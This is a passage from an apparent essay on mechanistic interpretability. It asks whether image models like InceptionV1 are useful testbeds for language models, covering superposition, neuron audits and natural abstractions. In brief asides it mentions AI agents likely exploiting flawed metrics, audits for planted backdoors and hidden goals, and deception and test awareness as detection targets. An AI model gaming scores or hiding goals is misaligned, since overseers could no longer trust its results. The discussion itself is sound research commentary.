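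Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's performance, $P_{\text{full}}$ is the strong model's performance at its full capability, and $P_{\text{trained}}$ is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak one. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a summary of the study, reports that the agents' work cost about $18,000 and that their method improved Claude Sonnet, a production model, by half a point, which was not statistically significant. The agents had developed the method on small Qwen language models, so it failed to transfer even though both systems process text.

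### When agents run the experiments

Agents like these make researchers' time less of a limit, so the price of a single run matters again. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described a two-week project in which two AI coding agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps by changing its optimizer and related settings. The agents did about 10,000 runs, which a person would struggle to devise and start, and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, or 1.4 hours per run. Over 10,000 runs, the difference between $3 and $20 per run is $170,000. Training 10,000 of Jordan's thumbnail classifiers would take just over seven hours on a single A100.

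This strengthens the argument for very small image models, but only for questions that such models can answer and a program can score. The agents in Prime Intellect's project had to reach a set prediction error in as few steps as possible, and they took 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. Interpretability has no score that researchers trust as much, and the automatic measures for image features often disagree. An agent that tries 10,000 ways of raising a flawed score is likely to find some that exploit the flaw. Finding planted trojans or hidden behaviours is a better target, but it doesn't require an image model.

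### Are larger models easier to interpret?

Some people doubt that small testbeds of any kind are a good idea. One comparison used in this debate is to climbing gear for big cliffs, which designers should test on big cliffs even if no test climb reaches the top. Small cliffs are easier to climb, but if the gear grips better on large ones, a designer who tests only on small ones will throw away good equipment. Some interpretability researchers report that more of their techniques work on larger and more capable language models, perhaps because those models organise their knowledge more neatly. Others tentatively expect larger models to be harder to interpret, even after allowing for the extra abilities that need explaining.

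Superposition offers a possible reason for the first view. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a toy model by Liu and colleagues in which features point in roughly random directions. In a space of $m$ dimensions, the squared overlap between two such features averages $1/m$. If $k$ other features are active at full strength, the false signal they add to the one being read has a typical size of

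$$\sqrt{k/m}$$

With 50 active features, that is about 0.26 in a model 768 numbers wide and 0.06 in one 16 times wider. Features should therefore be easier to separate in the wider model. But if the wider model also has 16 times as many features active at once, the advantage disappears. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Neurons aren't features, so this is only a hint that $k$ grows as well. Liu and colleagues found that the error of real language models falls with width at close to the rate their toy model predicts. But the review points out that their measurements of overlap come from the output layer alone and don't identify the cause in the rest of the network.

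*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) suggests how both camps could be right. It counts "Rosetta neurons", which have matching counterparts in independently trained networks. Larger models have more of these neurons, but they make up a smaller share of the total. The pattern appears in both language and vision models, and untrained networks have hardly any such neurons at any size. In the paper's simplified model, more features have a neuron almost entirely dedicated to them as the network grows, while the remaining neurons mix features in ways that differ between networks. A researcher looking for clean examples will therefore find more of them in a larger model, but an auditor who has to account for the whole network will find a larger share of it messy.

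An auditing method needs testing on the messy neurons, since a tool that works only on the clean ones could miss a flaw stored elsewhere. That favours at least one trial on a large model before much work goes into a method. The trial doesn't need a frontier laboratory's budget, because the developers of open models have already paid for the training. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model whose neurons AI agents described earlier in 2026, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. That takes about 6 billion operations, compared with 3 billion for InceptionV1 to process one photograph. The Qwen model takes up about 70 gigabytes at the usual precision, which just fits on a single 80-gigabyte A100.

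## Did lessons from image models hold for language models?

Lessons from a testbed have to hold for the models that matter, however cheap the testbed is. Superposition is the best lesson to check because it influenced the study of language models more than any other idea from image models. The first published example was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019. By 2023, superposition was the main argument for training SAEs on language models instead of reading their neurons directly. In October 2026, Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the two researchers had misread the circuit.

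### A car feature among dog neurons

*Zoom In* described a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This seemed to show that one neuron can have unrelated meanings, but a single example might have been an accident of training.

In the layer mixed4c, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects only cars. It fires when there are windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no equivalent. Instead, the car neuron feeds several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already isolated cars before it appeared to mix them with dogs, so the mixing seemed unlikely to be an accident. Olah and colleagues inferred that it was useful because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so the same neurons can detect both and leave others free.

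This saves neurons only if a later layer can separate the two again. Suppose two neurons both respond to dogs at full strength, and to cars at strengths of 0.6 and 0.2. If $d$ is the amount of dog in the picture and $c$ the amount of car, their activations are

$$a_1 = d + 0.6c \qquad a_2 = d + 0.2c$$

A later neuron can recover the car by computing

$$2.5\,a_1 - 2.5\,a_2 = c$$

because the dog cancels out. So the superposition reading makes a prediction about the weights. Somewhere further on, a neuron should combine the dog neurons in roughly this way. The published circuit covered only the first half of the story, in which the car signal goes in.

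### From one circuit to a research programme

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen in toy networks, which left open whether it explained the messy neurons of real models. A year later, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model whose neurons seemed impossible to interpret. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

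When researchers can't make sense of a network's neurons, they might suspect their tools or the network's design and try to improve them. But if the network has packed unrelated things together simply because they don't interfere, the grouping in any one neuron is arbitrary, and no tool for reading neurons will make sense of it. Researchers then have to separate them before they can study the network. This explanation, called superposition, led many researchers to study sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of the network's own parts.

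An SAE only approximates the activations it replaces, so inserting one into a language model makes the model's predictions worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that one of the best SAEs of the time usually made them as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit of SAE features means inserting SAEs at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse.

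### The circuit reread

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that no later neuron reads the combination that would recover the car. On this account, the network wasn't storing the car anywhere, and the circuit shows ordinary generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to more things, and ordinary composition, in which later layers build their features from earlier ones. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind the team ever showed, and knows of no other published example.

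It is harder to show that nothing reads a signal than to find something that does, since a faint combination spread over many neurons could escape notice. But the superposition interpretation predicts that something reads the signal, so its defenders need to find what does. The lack of a second example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few people examined individual neurons after the field turned to SAEs.

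Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's 19 October 2026 article on the essay. This contradicts *Zoom In*, which considered and rejected a shared property after looking at feature visualizations. If Cammarata is right, people looking at those visualizations noticed the fur and the shiny metal but missed the outline.

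It is also easy to find a shared shape when looking for one. Drawings could settle whether the neuron responds to the V, as they settled much of the dispute over curve detectors. An experimenter would show the neuron V shapes without fur or metal, varying the angle a few degrees at a time. If the new explanation is right, the neuron should respond strongly to the right V and weakly to cat faces and cars with the V hidden.

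### InceptionV1 with its design repaired

Almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools, which made the layers look worse than they were. To test this, Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. Cammarata counts 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons in the new version as easily interpretable.

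Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests superposition more directly. If networks use the same neuron for unrelated things when they run short of neurons, this should happen most in the smallest versions. Cammarata found instead that neurons in smaller versions respond to broader categories. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars.

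This is the best evidence in the essay because it varies the shortage that is supposed to cause superposition. But it doesn't refute the results from toy networks. The features in those networks had nothing in common, so the networks could only pack them together or drop some. Kinds of car look alike, so a network can also merge them with little loss.

A clean retrained network also doesn't prove that the original was clean, because it would look much the same if the new architecture had removed real superposition. Cammarata responds by retraining the original design, which still produces messy late layers, and following its least legible neurons as they develop. These neurons grow into what Cammarata calls reasonable, adjacent territory. Choosing the least legible neurons is the right approach, although someone still has to judge what counts as adjacent. The clean retrained network is also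 hard to reconcile with the human studies that found newer image models no more interpretable than InceptionV1, since later architectural improvements should have helped those models too.

Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step follows from the one before. The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 study of CLIP that Cammarata co-wrote. Cammarata describes the subsection as forgotten.

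An auditor who knows a neuron's core meaning can guess where to look for the others if they branched out from that core, but not if they were packed together arbitrarily. However, a chain of small steps can link almost anything ("cat" is one letter away from "car"), so a plausible chain made up afterwards is weak evidence of branching. Saved copies of the network from different points in training provide a better check, because they show whether the intermediate step came first.

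### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata's claim about language models rests partly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In these audits, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. InceptionV1's neurons can't go below zero, because ReLU prevents it. Qwen's neurons have a different design, called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input $x$:

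$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x) \qquad \text{where } \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $g$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed lists of weights. When $a$ is negative, the neuron pushes the model's output the opposite way. Describing the two signs separately makes sense, but it also raises the count. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative has two clean poles, though a researcher in 2020 would have called it polysemantic.

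The 90 per cent figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before it stops counting. For example, one neuron detects the Titanic, but its weaker activations include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. An automatic tool had assigned unrelated functions to this neuron, often because it used only the preceding text and failed to detect that the neuron was responding to "boat" coming next. Cammarata treats the 90 per cent as a rough guide and warns against optimizing it. The rise from 1.7 per cent in 2023 therefore reflects a mix of newer models, better tools and a different way of counting.

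Arora, Wu and colleagues had compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features, and found that the neuron circuits didn't need far more parts, as they should if each concept is spread over many neurons. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a verb to match a singular or a plural subject. This result doesn't depend on deciding what counts as one job, because a circuit can be useful even when some of its neurons do other things in other sentences.

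Goodfire's companion paper, from November 2026, also shifts attention from meaning to function. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's firings into "modes" based on the earlier neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use its output. Most neurons have a single mode, or one whose effects far outweigh the others'. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest few per cent of activations in each direction. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

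On this approach, a neuron that fires for two unrelated topics can count as having one function if the rest of the network uses both firings in the same way. That definition is sensible for tracing a computation. It is less helpful for detecting a dangerous topic, because the neuron would also fire for the harmless one.

Part 1 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* examines two further reasons why researchers had abandoned neurons. The first was that the meaning of a direction seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to relate. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This turned out to be true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But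 most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what a neuron contributes. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when a number in another list changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the result to turn a vector from the middle of the model into a set of concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions corrupts the average, and that an improved lens that discards those positions finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Any error in the original lens would carry over into the neurons' apparent meanings. The experiments that switched neurons off or moved their outputs are a useful check because they change the model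 itself.

### What the sceptics dispute

Online readers were enthusiastic about the essay, and MIT Technology Review sought out people who didn't share their enthusiasm. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

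Potts's complaint was fairer in October than it is now, since the two technical papers came out in November. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be true. Suppose that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, and that a step in the model's reasoning passes through ten of them. If the poles were independent, the chance that all ten had one main job would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. Even if all ten did, naming their jobs wouldn't explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and says that some readers have taken the claims too far.

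inneratom-ai objected to the sparsity figures in the companion paper because they come from a single model. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family need more neurons for each token even though the share falls, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 in the largest, because the total number grows 36-fold. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse on a fuller count. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the experts, the blocks to which the model sends only some tokens, but they left one block that is always on untouched. When inneratom-ai included that block, the share rose to about 18 per cent.

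A second finding from inneratom-ai is that, in two models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted among the experts. A component called the router sends each token to an expert. If it sends all the tokens about chemistry to one expert, the neurons there will appear to specialize in whatever that group contains. Sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. The model that Goodfire studied may differ, because a token's meaning has much less influence on where that model's router sends it.

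In another forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises both Goodfire pieces but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures. testingthewaters thinks some of the work probably does transfer. The worry is reasonable in a debate about drawing too many conclusions from InceptionV1.

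### Superposition may have moved

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is near its full capacity, but not in the neurons. One reason is that if every part of the network overlapped its features, there would be too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use up more than the overlap saved. Another is that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. GPT-2 small, for example, has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers, all writing to a stream only 768 numbers wide, so there are 48 neurons for each dimension.

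If this is right, readable neurons don't guarantee readable circuits. The direct connection between an earlier neuron and a later one depends on how far the direction the first writes, $w_i$, overlaps with the direction the second reads, $r_j$:

$$V_{ij} = r_j \cdot w_i$$

With so many directions in such a small space, most of these overlaps can't be exactly zero, even between unrelated neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study the resulting connections. They define an interference weight as one of these connections that is useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. Someone reading the weights could easily mistake it for part of a circuit. In an earlier toy model, how much removing a weight changed the model's error predicted whether that weight belonged to the real circuit. The new study looks for interference weights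 in a trained one-layer transformer. Anthropic's researchers had found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, went unused over millions of tokens.

Turner and colleagues published their study in August 2026, before Cammarata's essay, and assumed that a language model's neurons are polysemantic. Interference weights would be a problem even without that assumption, because they come from the narrowness of the residual stream. The original InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so if Linsefors is right, image work supported a true idea with a bad example, from a network where the idea didn't apply. Concluding from the retrained classifier that language models have no superposition anywhere would also be a mistake, because it would again generalize from an image model to language models.

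### Did image models mislead the field or correct it?

Lessons from image models arguably misled research on language models. Olah and colleagues had checked their curve detectors in four classifiers of different design, but their evidence for deliberate mixing of features within neurons came from a single circuit in one network with a defective architecture. Researchers then spent years building substitutes for neurons, although according to Cammarata they could have read the neurons directly.

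This charge is fair only if Cammarata's rereading is correct and language researchers needed the image evidence to reach their diagnosis. The second condition is doubtful. Tigges and colleagues include a 2018 paper about words, by Sanjeev Arora and others, in the literature behind superposition. It found that the vector for an ambiguous word, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and that a sparse method could separate them. That is most of the argument for SAEs, and it appeared two years before *Zoom In*. Language researchers also had many unreadable neurons in their own models, including BERT's neuron 221 and those in the 2023 model whose median neuron scored zero. They might well have reached the same diagnosis if nobody had ever studied InceptionV1.

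The opposing argument is that image models made the error easy to find. The claim concerned named neurons in a public network, so anyone could look for the missing component that was supposed to use their output. Cammarata could also change only the architecture and repeat the experiment at many sizes, since a run at the original size cost an estimated $3. Such experiments are much better evidence of a cause than an audit of one finished language model. But the argument holds only if researchers learned something from the retrained classifiers that they couldn't have learned as easily from language models.

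Its weak point is timing. Architectures that help deep layers learn existed before *Zoom In*, and the experiment was always feasible, yet the correction took more than six years. Easy tests only help if someone thinks to run them. The language results also came partly from other work. Arora, Wu and colleagues published by November 2025, nearly a year before Cammarata's essay, and the study of neurons in language models had never stopped. Tigges and colleagues cite examples from 2021 onwards.

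Language researchers could have learned without image models that neurons are more readable than they had thought, and to a considerable extent they did. The image work added an explanation of what had gone wrong. Researchers could have found that explanation with language models too, since a GPT-2 small run costs about $20 and they could vary its design in the same way. The best argument that the image work played a larger role is that Cammarata had helped find the original circuit and so was well placed to doubt it.

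### Other lessons

*Zoom In* also claimed that features correspond to directions in a network's activations. If so, adding more of a direction should give more of the same feature, and adding two directions should give both features. Researchers have relied on this to steer language models, often successfully. But in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector $v$ that can steer a language model towards four different tasks. Adding $\alpha v$ steers the model towards one of them, depending only on the strength $\alpha$. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but steer the model to an unrelated task when added together. These results show that a direction alone needn't have a fixed meaning, but not how often ordinary steering goes wrong, because Hewitt deliberately searched for counterexamples.

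Several other findings and methods have made the journey, with mixed results.

| Finding or method | Where researchers first used it | What happened in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Features as directions | InceptionV1 | Steering often works, but Hewitt's vectors change meaning with their strength |
| Similar neurons in separately trained networks | Image classifiers | Carried over, though they make up a smaller share of larger networks |
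| Feature visualization by gradient | Image classifiers | Did not carry over; AI agents that write text now do a similar job |
| Reading a circuit from its weights | InceptionV1's curve detectors | Harder, because interference weights can look like real connections |
| Neurons that branch out from a core meaning | CLIP, which handles images and text | Carried over, by Cammarata's account |
| Audits for planted flaws | Image classifiers | Carried over, with many more models than image researchers had |
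| Scrambling a network's weights to test a method | Heatmaps for photographs | Carried over, and exposed a weakness in the usual scores for SAE features |
| Sparse autoencoders | Largely language models | Went the other way, when Gorton applied them to InceptionV1 |

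## Are pictures closer to the world than text?

Most arguments for studying image models treat them as stand-ins for language models. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote instead at the end of 2024 that interpretability should mostly focus on image networks, and that the field's focus on language models is a mistake.

John Wentworth's larger aim is to find natural abstractions, the concepts that any capable mind would form because of how the world is structured. Researchers could then look inside an AI for a concept they want it to pursue and redirect the AI towards it. The standard example in his *The Plan* (2025) is a box of gas. Molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their motion grows exponentially, and soon only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict anything. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up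 using those three quantities.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have tried to define mathematically what makes such a summary natural. Divide a system into parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$. In a simple version of their definition, a summary $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it approximately satisfies

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

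The first condition means that once someone knows $\Lambda$, one part gives no further information about the others. The second, where $H$ measures uncertainty, means that any single part is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The colour of a painted wall roughly meets both conditions. Any patch of a photograph of the wall reveals the colour, and once someone knows the colour, the scratches in one patch give no information about the scratches in another.

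### The argument in steps

Wentworth made the case for images in a few lines, then defended it in a long exchange with commenters. Here is his argument in order.

1. People care about what happens in the physical world. An AI that kills people is a catastrophe, but one that writes a sentence about killing people need not be.
2. To judge an AI by its internals, researchers therefore have to know how something inside the network relates to things outside it.
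3. They can't work that out without knowing what kinds of pattern the world contains, because those patterns are what the network has learned to represent.
4. Pixels relate to physical things more simply than words do.
5. Researchers should therefore learn to get from internals to the environment on image models first.

The third step is partly a criticism of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which assume that only a few of a model's many features are active at once. Wentworth agrees that the world often looks like this but doubts that sparse features capture nearly all of its patterns. The curves in InceptionV1 may be an example of a pattern they miss, since an SAE divided them into many separate features where Fel and colleagues found a single loop.

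Basic optics supports the fourth step. In a simple camera with focal length $f$, a point at sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ appears in the picture at

$$u = \frac{fX}{Z} \qquad v = \frac{fY}{Z}$$

A dog twice as far away appears half as tall in a picture, but no similar equation connects a dog to the word "dog", because whether a writer mentions the dog depends on what the writer knows and wants to say. Wentworth imagines a researcher who finds a statistical link between "human" and "dog" inside a language model. That link is a fact about texts, and working out what it implies about actual humans and dogs is itself a hard problem. A link between the human and dog parts of a generated picture is more direct evidence of where dogs tend to be in relation to people.

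The link between pictures and the world is still not very direct. People choose what to photograph, and they often pose their subjects first. Stable Diffusion also learned from pictures paired with captions, so language helped shape what it represents.

### Which step is the messy one?

Some commenters thought Wentworth had this backwards. One called images a mess, because each is a grid of coloured dots that records a three-dimensional scene from one angle. Text is clean by comparison and fits the concepts people already have, such as chairs. A model that receives pixels has to work out that there is a chair before it can do much else, while a sentence containing the word "chair" tells the model this directly.

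The two sides are talking about different steps. Pixels have a simpler relationship to the world than words do, but it is harder to get from them to a concept. By the camera equations, a chair twice as large and twice as far away produces the same pixels, so a network needs other clues to tell the two apart. Each pixel also carries less meaning than a word, which probably explains why transformers that predict pictures one pixel at a time need more data for their size than language models do. In recent results on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the best use of training compute was over 400 pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens for language models.

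Wentworth answers that this preprocessing is one of the main things researchers need to understand, perhaps the main one. With text, human writers did much of it before training began. Another commenter pointed out that many of the simplest and most robust concepts are nouns, which a language model receives ready-made as tokens, so researchers learn little by finding them inside the model. To find a dog in an image generator, a researcher has to learn something about how pixels make up a dog.

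This is a good answer for someone who wants to know how networks build concepts from raw observations. But alignment researchers also worry about things that have no particular appearance, such as lies, promises and consent. A commenter on the 2025 plan suggested that concepts like love and humour may come naturally to people because of how human minds work, and much less naturally to an AI. If so, studying how networks represent physical scenes may never lead researchers to those concepts, which people at least discuss often in text.

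Other kinds of data are also close to the world. One commenter asked whether speech recordings would work as well as images, and nothing in the five steps rules them out. A simulated fluid is even closer, because the researcher has the system's full state and doesn't need a camera. Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, but by the end of 2024 this had produced nothing notable.

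### Does it matter what a network learned from?

Another commenter objected that interpretability researchers aren't yet trying to find out whether an AI will kill anyone. They are still asking much more basic questions, such as why networks divide into modules, how networks correct errors in their own activations, and whether the complexity of a network made of independent circuits is the sum of the circuits' complexities. The answers should be much the same whether the network learned from text or from pictures, because both text and photographs reflect the structure of the real world. The commenter would avoid a made-up domain, because its statistics might not resemble anything a serious AI has to model.

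Some evidence supports this view. In both vision and language models, the share of neurons with counterparts in separately trained networks falls as the models get larger.

Wentworth agreed that researchers ask only about the insides of networks, and said this was exactly the problem. He thought they do so largely because they study language models, which make the step from network to environment look impossibly advanced. He expected that step to be much easier with image models, and the rest to be a matter of iteration and ordinary science. The commenter conceded that image models suit someone working directly on that step, but thought researchers had good ways to approach other important problems without starting there.

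Auditors have since made some progress on language models without a theory of how internals relate to the world. In 2025, teams found a planted goal partly by inspecting SAE features. But that goal was to get high scores from a program that rates text, so the teams never had to connect anything in the model to a physical object, and work like this doesn't test Wentworth's step.

He also worries that findings about today's networks won't be useful for future ones. A large reasoning model may in effect simulate a society of people talking, which changes how any one token relates to what the system does in the world. This seems to be a worse problem for image generators, which are even less like such a system. Wentworth would have to reply that he is looking for facts about the environment, and that the energy of a gas remains a good summary of it whatever network comes next. That reply works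 only if the theory can find such summaries for things much more complicated than a gas.

### Concepts without names

The commenter who praised Stable Diffusion's small size made a second argument for image models in the same 2024 discussion under Joseph's article. Language researchers usually start from a concept that already has a name, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for its circuit. Nobody looks for the circuits that identify categories people have never named, even if those categories help a model predict text. The commenter invented the word "frobnoloids" for one such category. When researchers find a feature with a recognisable but unfamiliar pattern, they tend to rate it as less interpretable. The commenter suspected that these unnamed categories account for much of the advantage language models have over older programs.

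Image generators make this habit harder to keep up. Someone looking at a generated picture can see that the model has learned how light falls through a curtain, but may be unable to state the rule. Painters, photographers and lighting experts have words for some of this, but the commenter expected those words to cover relatively little of what the models do. The argument is weaker for classifiers like InceptionV1, because their designers give them a list of named classes to learn.

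Joseph went further in reply, suggesting that language might be a special case of other kinds of data, much as school algebra is a special case of abstract algebra. Many interpretability researchers assume instead that other kinds of data will turn out to be an extension of language, or a special case of it. In Joseph's view, language divides perception into convenient pieces, and English is only one way of doing it. A future AI might sense magnetic fields, as turtles do, and divide them up in ways that no human language has words for. A limited vocabulary already causes errors. A vision transformer restricted to ImageNet's 1,000 classes labelled a picture of children playing with a lion "abaya", a type of robe. Joseph described these ideas as intuitions that still needed formalizing.

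The comparison with algebra goes further than the record supports. A theorem about groups applies to the integers because they satisfy its assumptions. Feature visualization didn't carry over from images to text, because text can't change smoothly. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely on text, the supposed special case, and then applied them to images.

It is also doubtful that images force anyone to face unnamed concepts. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 are a good example of researchers finding something nobody had predicted. But Joseph's later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, describes several ways of attaching English words to the parts of an image model. One is TEXTSPAN, which Gandelsman and colleagues applied to the attention heads of CLIP. Because CLIP represents pictures and phrases in the same space,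 each phrase also gives a direction $t$ in that space. From a fixed list of phrases $T$, the method chooses the one that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output $h(x)$ across pictures $x$:

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t \in T}\ \mathrm{Var}_x\,\langle h(x), t\rangle$$

It then removes that direction from the outputs and repeats the search. A concept without a name can't be on the list, so a head that detects such a concept gets the listed phrases that fit best.

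Another method is to have a vision-language model describe the pictures that activate a neuron. Joseph's team gave GPT-4o such pictures with the active areas highlighted. When the neuron was responding to branches in the background, GPT-4o named the faces and bodies of birds, a rabbit's face and a dog's body. With pictures of frogs among leaves, it kept choosing the frogs when the neuron was responding to the leaves. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but these errors show that familiar objects can distract from the right answer in pictures too.

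Joseph's ship example somewhat supports the idea that words lose information. An image generator given the description of one SAE feature, "image of a ship", produced ships, some of them cartoons, that were unlike those that had activated the feature. The generator's biases may explain part of the difference.

In the click test that Colin and colleagues ran on vision transformers, people recognised features about equally well whether or not the model was trained with text. Average scores were 75.6 for the two models trained with text, CLIP and SigLIP, and 75.3 for the two trained on images alone, DINOv2 and DINOv3. If language training gave image models more familiar concepts, the first pair's features should have been noticeably easier to recognise. Four models are too few to settle the question, but the results give no sign that training without language makes a model's concepts stranger.

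Researchers can also look for unnamed concepts in language models. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's firings by their causes and effects, which doesn't require a word for the concept. The warning about names is worth taking seriously, but mainly as a reason to change how researchers choose and describe features.

### The editor that taught its makers little

Around the start of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months applying their theory to an image editor. They hoped to turn the editor into a product so that users' reactions would show how well the theory worked. They planned to find natural latents inside an existing image generator and change them. If natural latents matched human concepts better than earlier methods did, a user could move one person's head in a picture and leave everything else looking natural.

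They deliberately worked quickly, trying the easiest and crudest option at each step. They hoped this might be enough, and that if it wasn't, the failure would be informative. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from it that they now consider the project a major mistake.

Wentworth had reported that a similar idea worked quite well in an earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits. When a commenter asked about the contrast, he said the two experiments had been about equally successful, but he and Lorell had raised their standard. The first experiment counted as a success if it changed anything in any natural way. That makes the earlier success less impressive than it sounded, though getting a comparable result from a much larger network is some progress.

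One rushed attempt is weak evidence about whether natural latents exist, and Wentworth had expected that putting the theory into practice would normally take many rounds of work. It also doesn't show that image generators are a bad place to try. Goodfire's *painting with concepts* presents a tool that changes a generator's activations through an SAE, letting a user paint the concept of an animal opening its mouth onto a dragon, for example. This is close to the kind of edit Wentworth and Lorell wanted, so the problem was probably in their theory or their shortcuts. But Goodfire's examples are demonstrations, and a convincing edit doesn't prove that the SAE has found categories that reflect the structure of the world.

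The failure weakens the hope that images provide quick feedback on a theory. Anyone can see from the picture that a head has moved badly, but not whether the theory was wrong, the approximation was too crude, or the network represented heads in some other way. The curve experiments were more informative because the researchers changed one property at a time and had a definite prediction to test.

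By the end of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell had begun another project with an image generator. The 2025 plan reports no result from it, and their main focus had moved to finding the next piece of theory. Wentworth still wants to train networks of different designs, ideally on images or video, and look for patterns they all represent in the same way. He describes this work as wide open and less well understood than the work that starts from physical systems such as gases. The argument for putting image models first has therefore led to no image-model result that other alignment researchers could build on.

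A commenter on the 2025 plan also questioned the theory that such experiments would test, arguing that natural latents lumped together very different things, such as one particular tree and the general category of trees. The commenter had tried to sort abstractions into finer types by studying language, but judged even that attempt too abstract. They recommended studying particular words in detail first and generalizing slowly.

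## Why do critics call vision work a detour?

Someone could accept most of the case for image models, including Wentworth's point about pixels, and still think that an alignment researcher starting a project today should work on a language model. The argument that follows combines points from several critics.

1. The AI systems most likely to cause a catastrophe are agents built on language models.
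2. To prevent one, researchers have to detect deception, hidden reasoning, and a model's awareness that it is in a test.
3. These behaviours need goals, instructions or language, and image models have none of them.
4. Powerful agents are arriving quickly, which leaves little time to develop a method on one kind of model and adapt it to another.
5. So the next researcher should work on language models.

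The conclusion is about where one more researcher should work, and it doesn't imply that nobody should study images. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made this distinction in early 2023, in a list of open problems for people entering the field. The work on InceptionV1 was one of the main things that had convinced him that reverse-engineering a neural network was possible at all. But he wanted to understand a human-level system well enough to help align it, and he thought language models were far more likely than image models to be a core part of such a system. He guessed that, other things being equal, additional effort should go to language models.

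Nanda hedged this guess heavily. He considered it very suspect to speculate about which architectures and kinds of data would matter, and he wanted the field to have a diverse portfolio. He also thought people often do their best research on whatever fascinates them.

### The fusion plant

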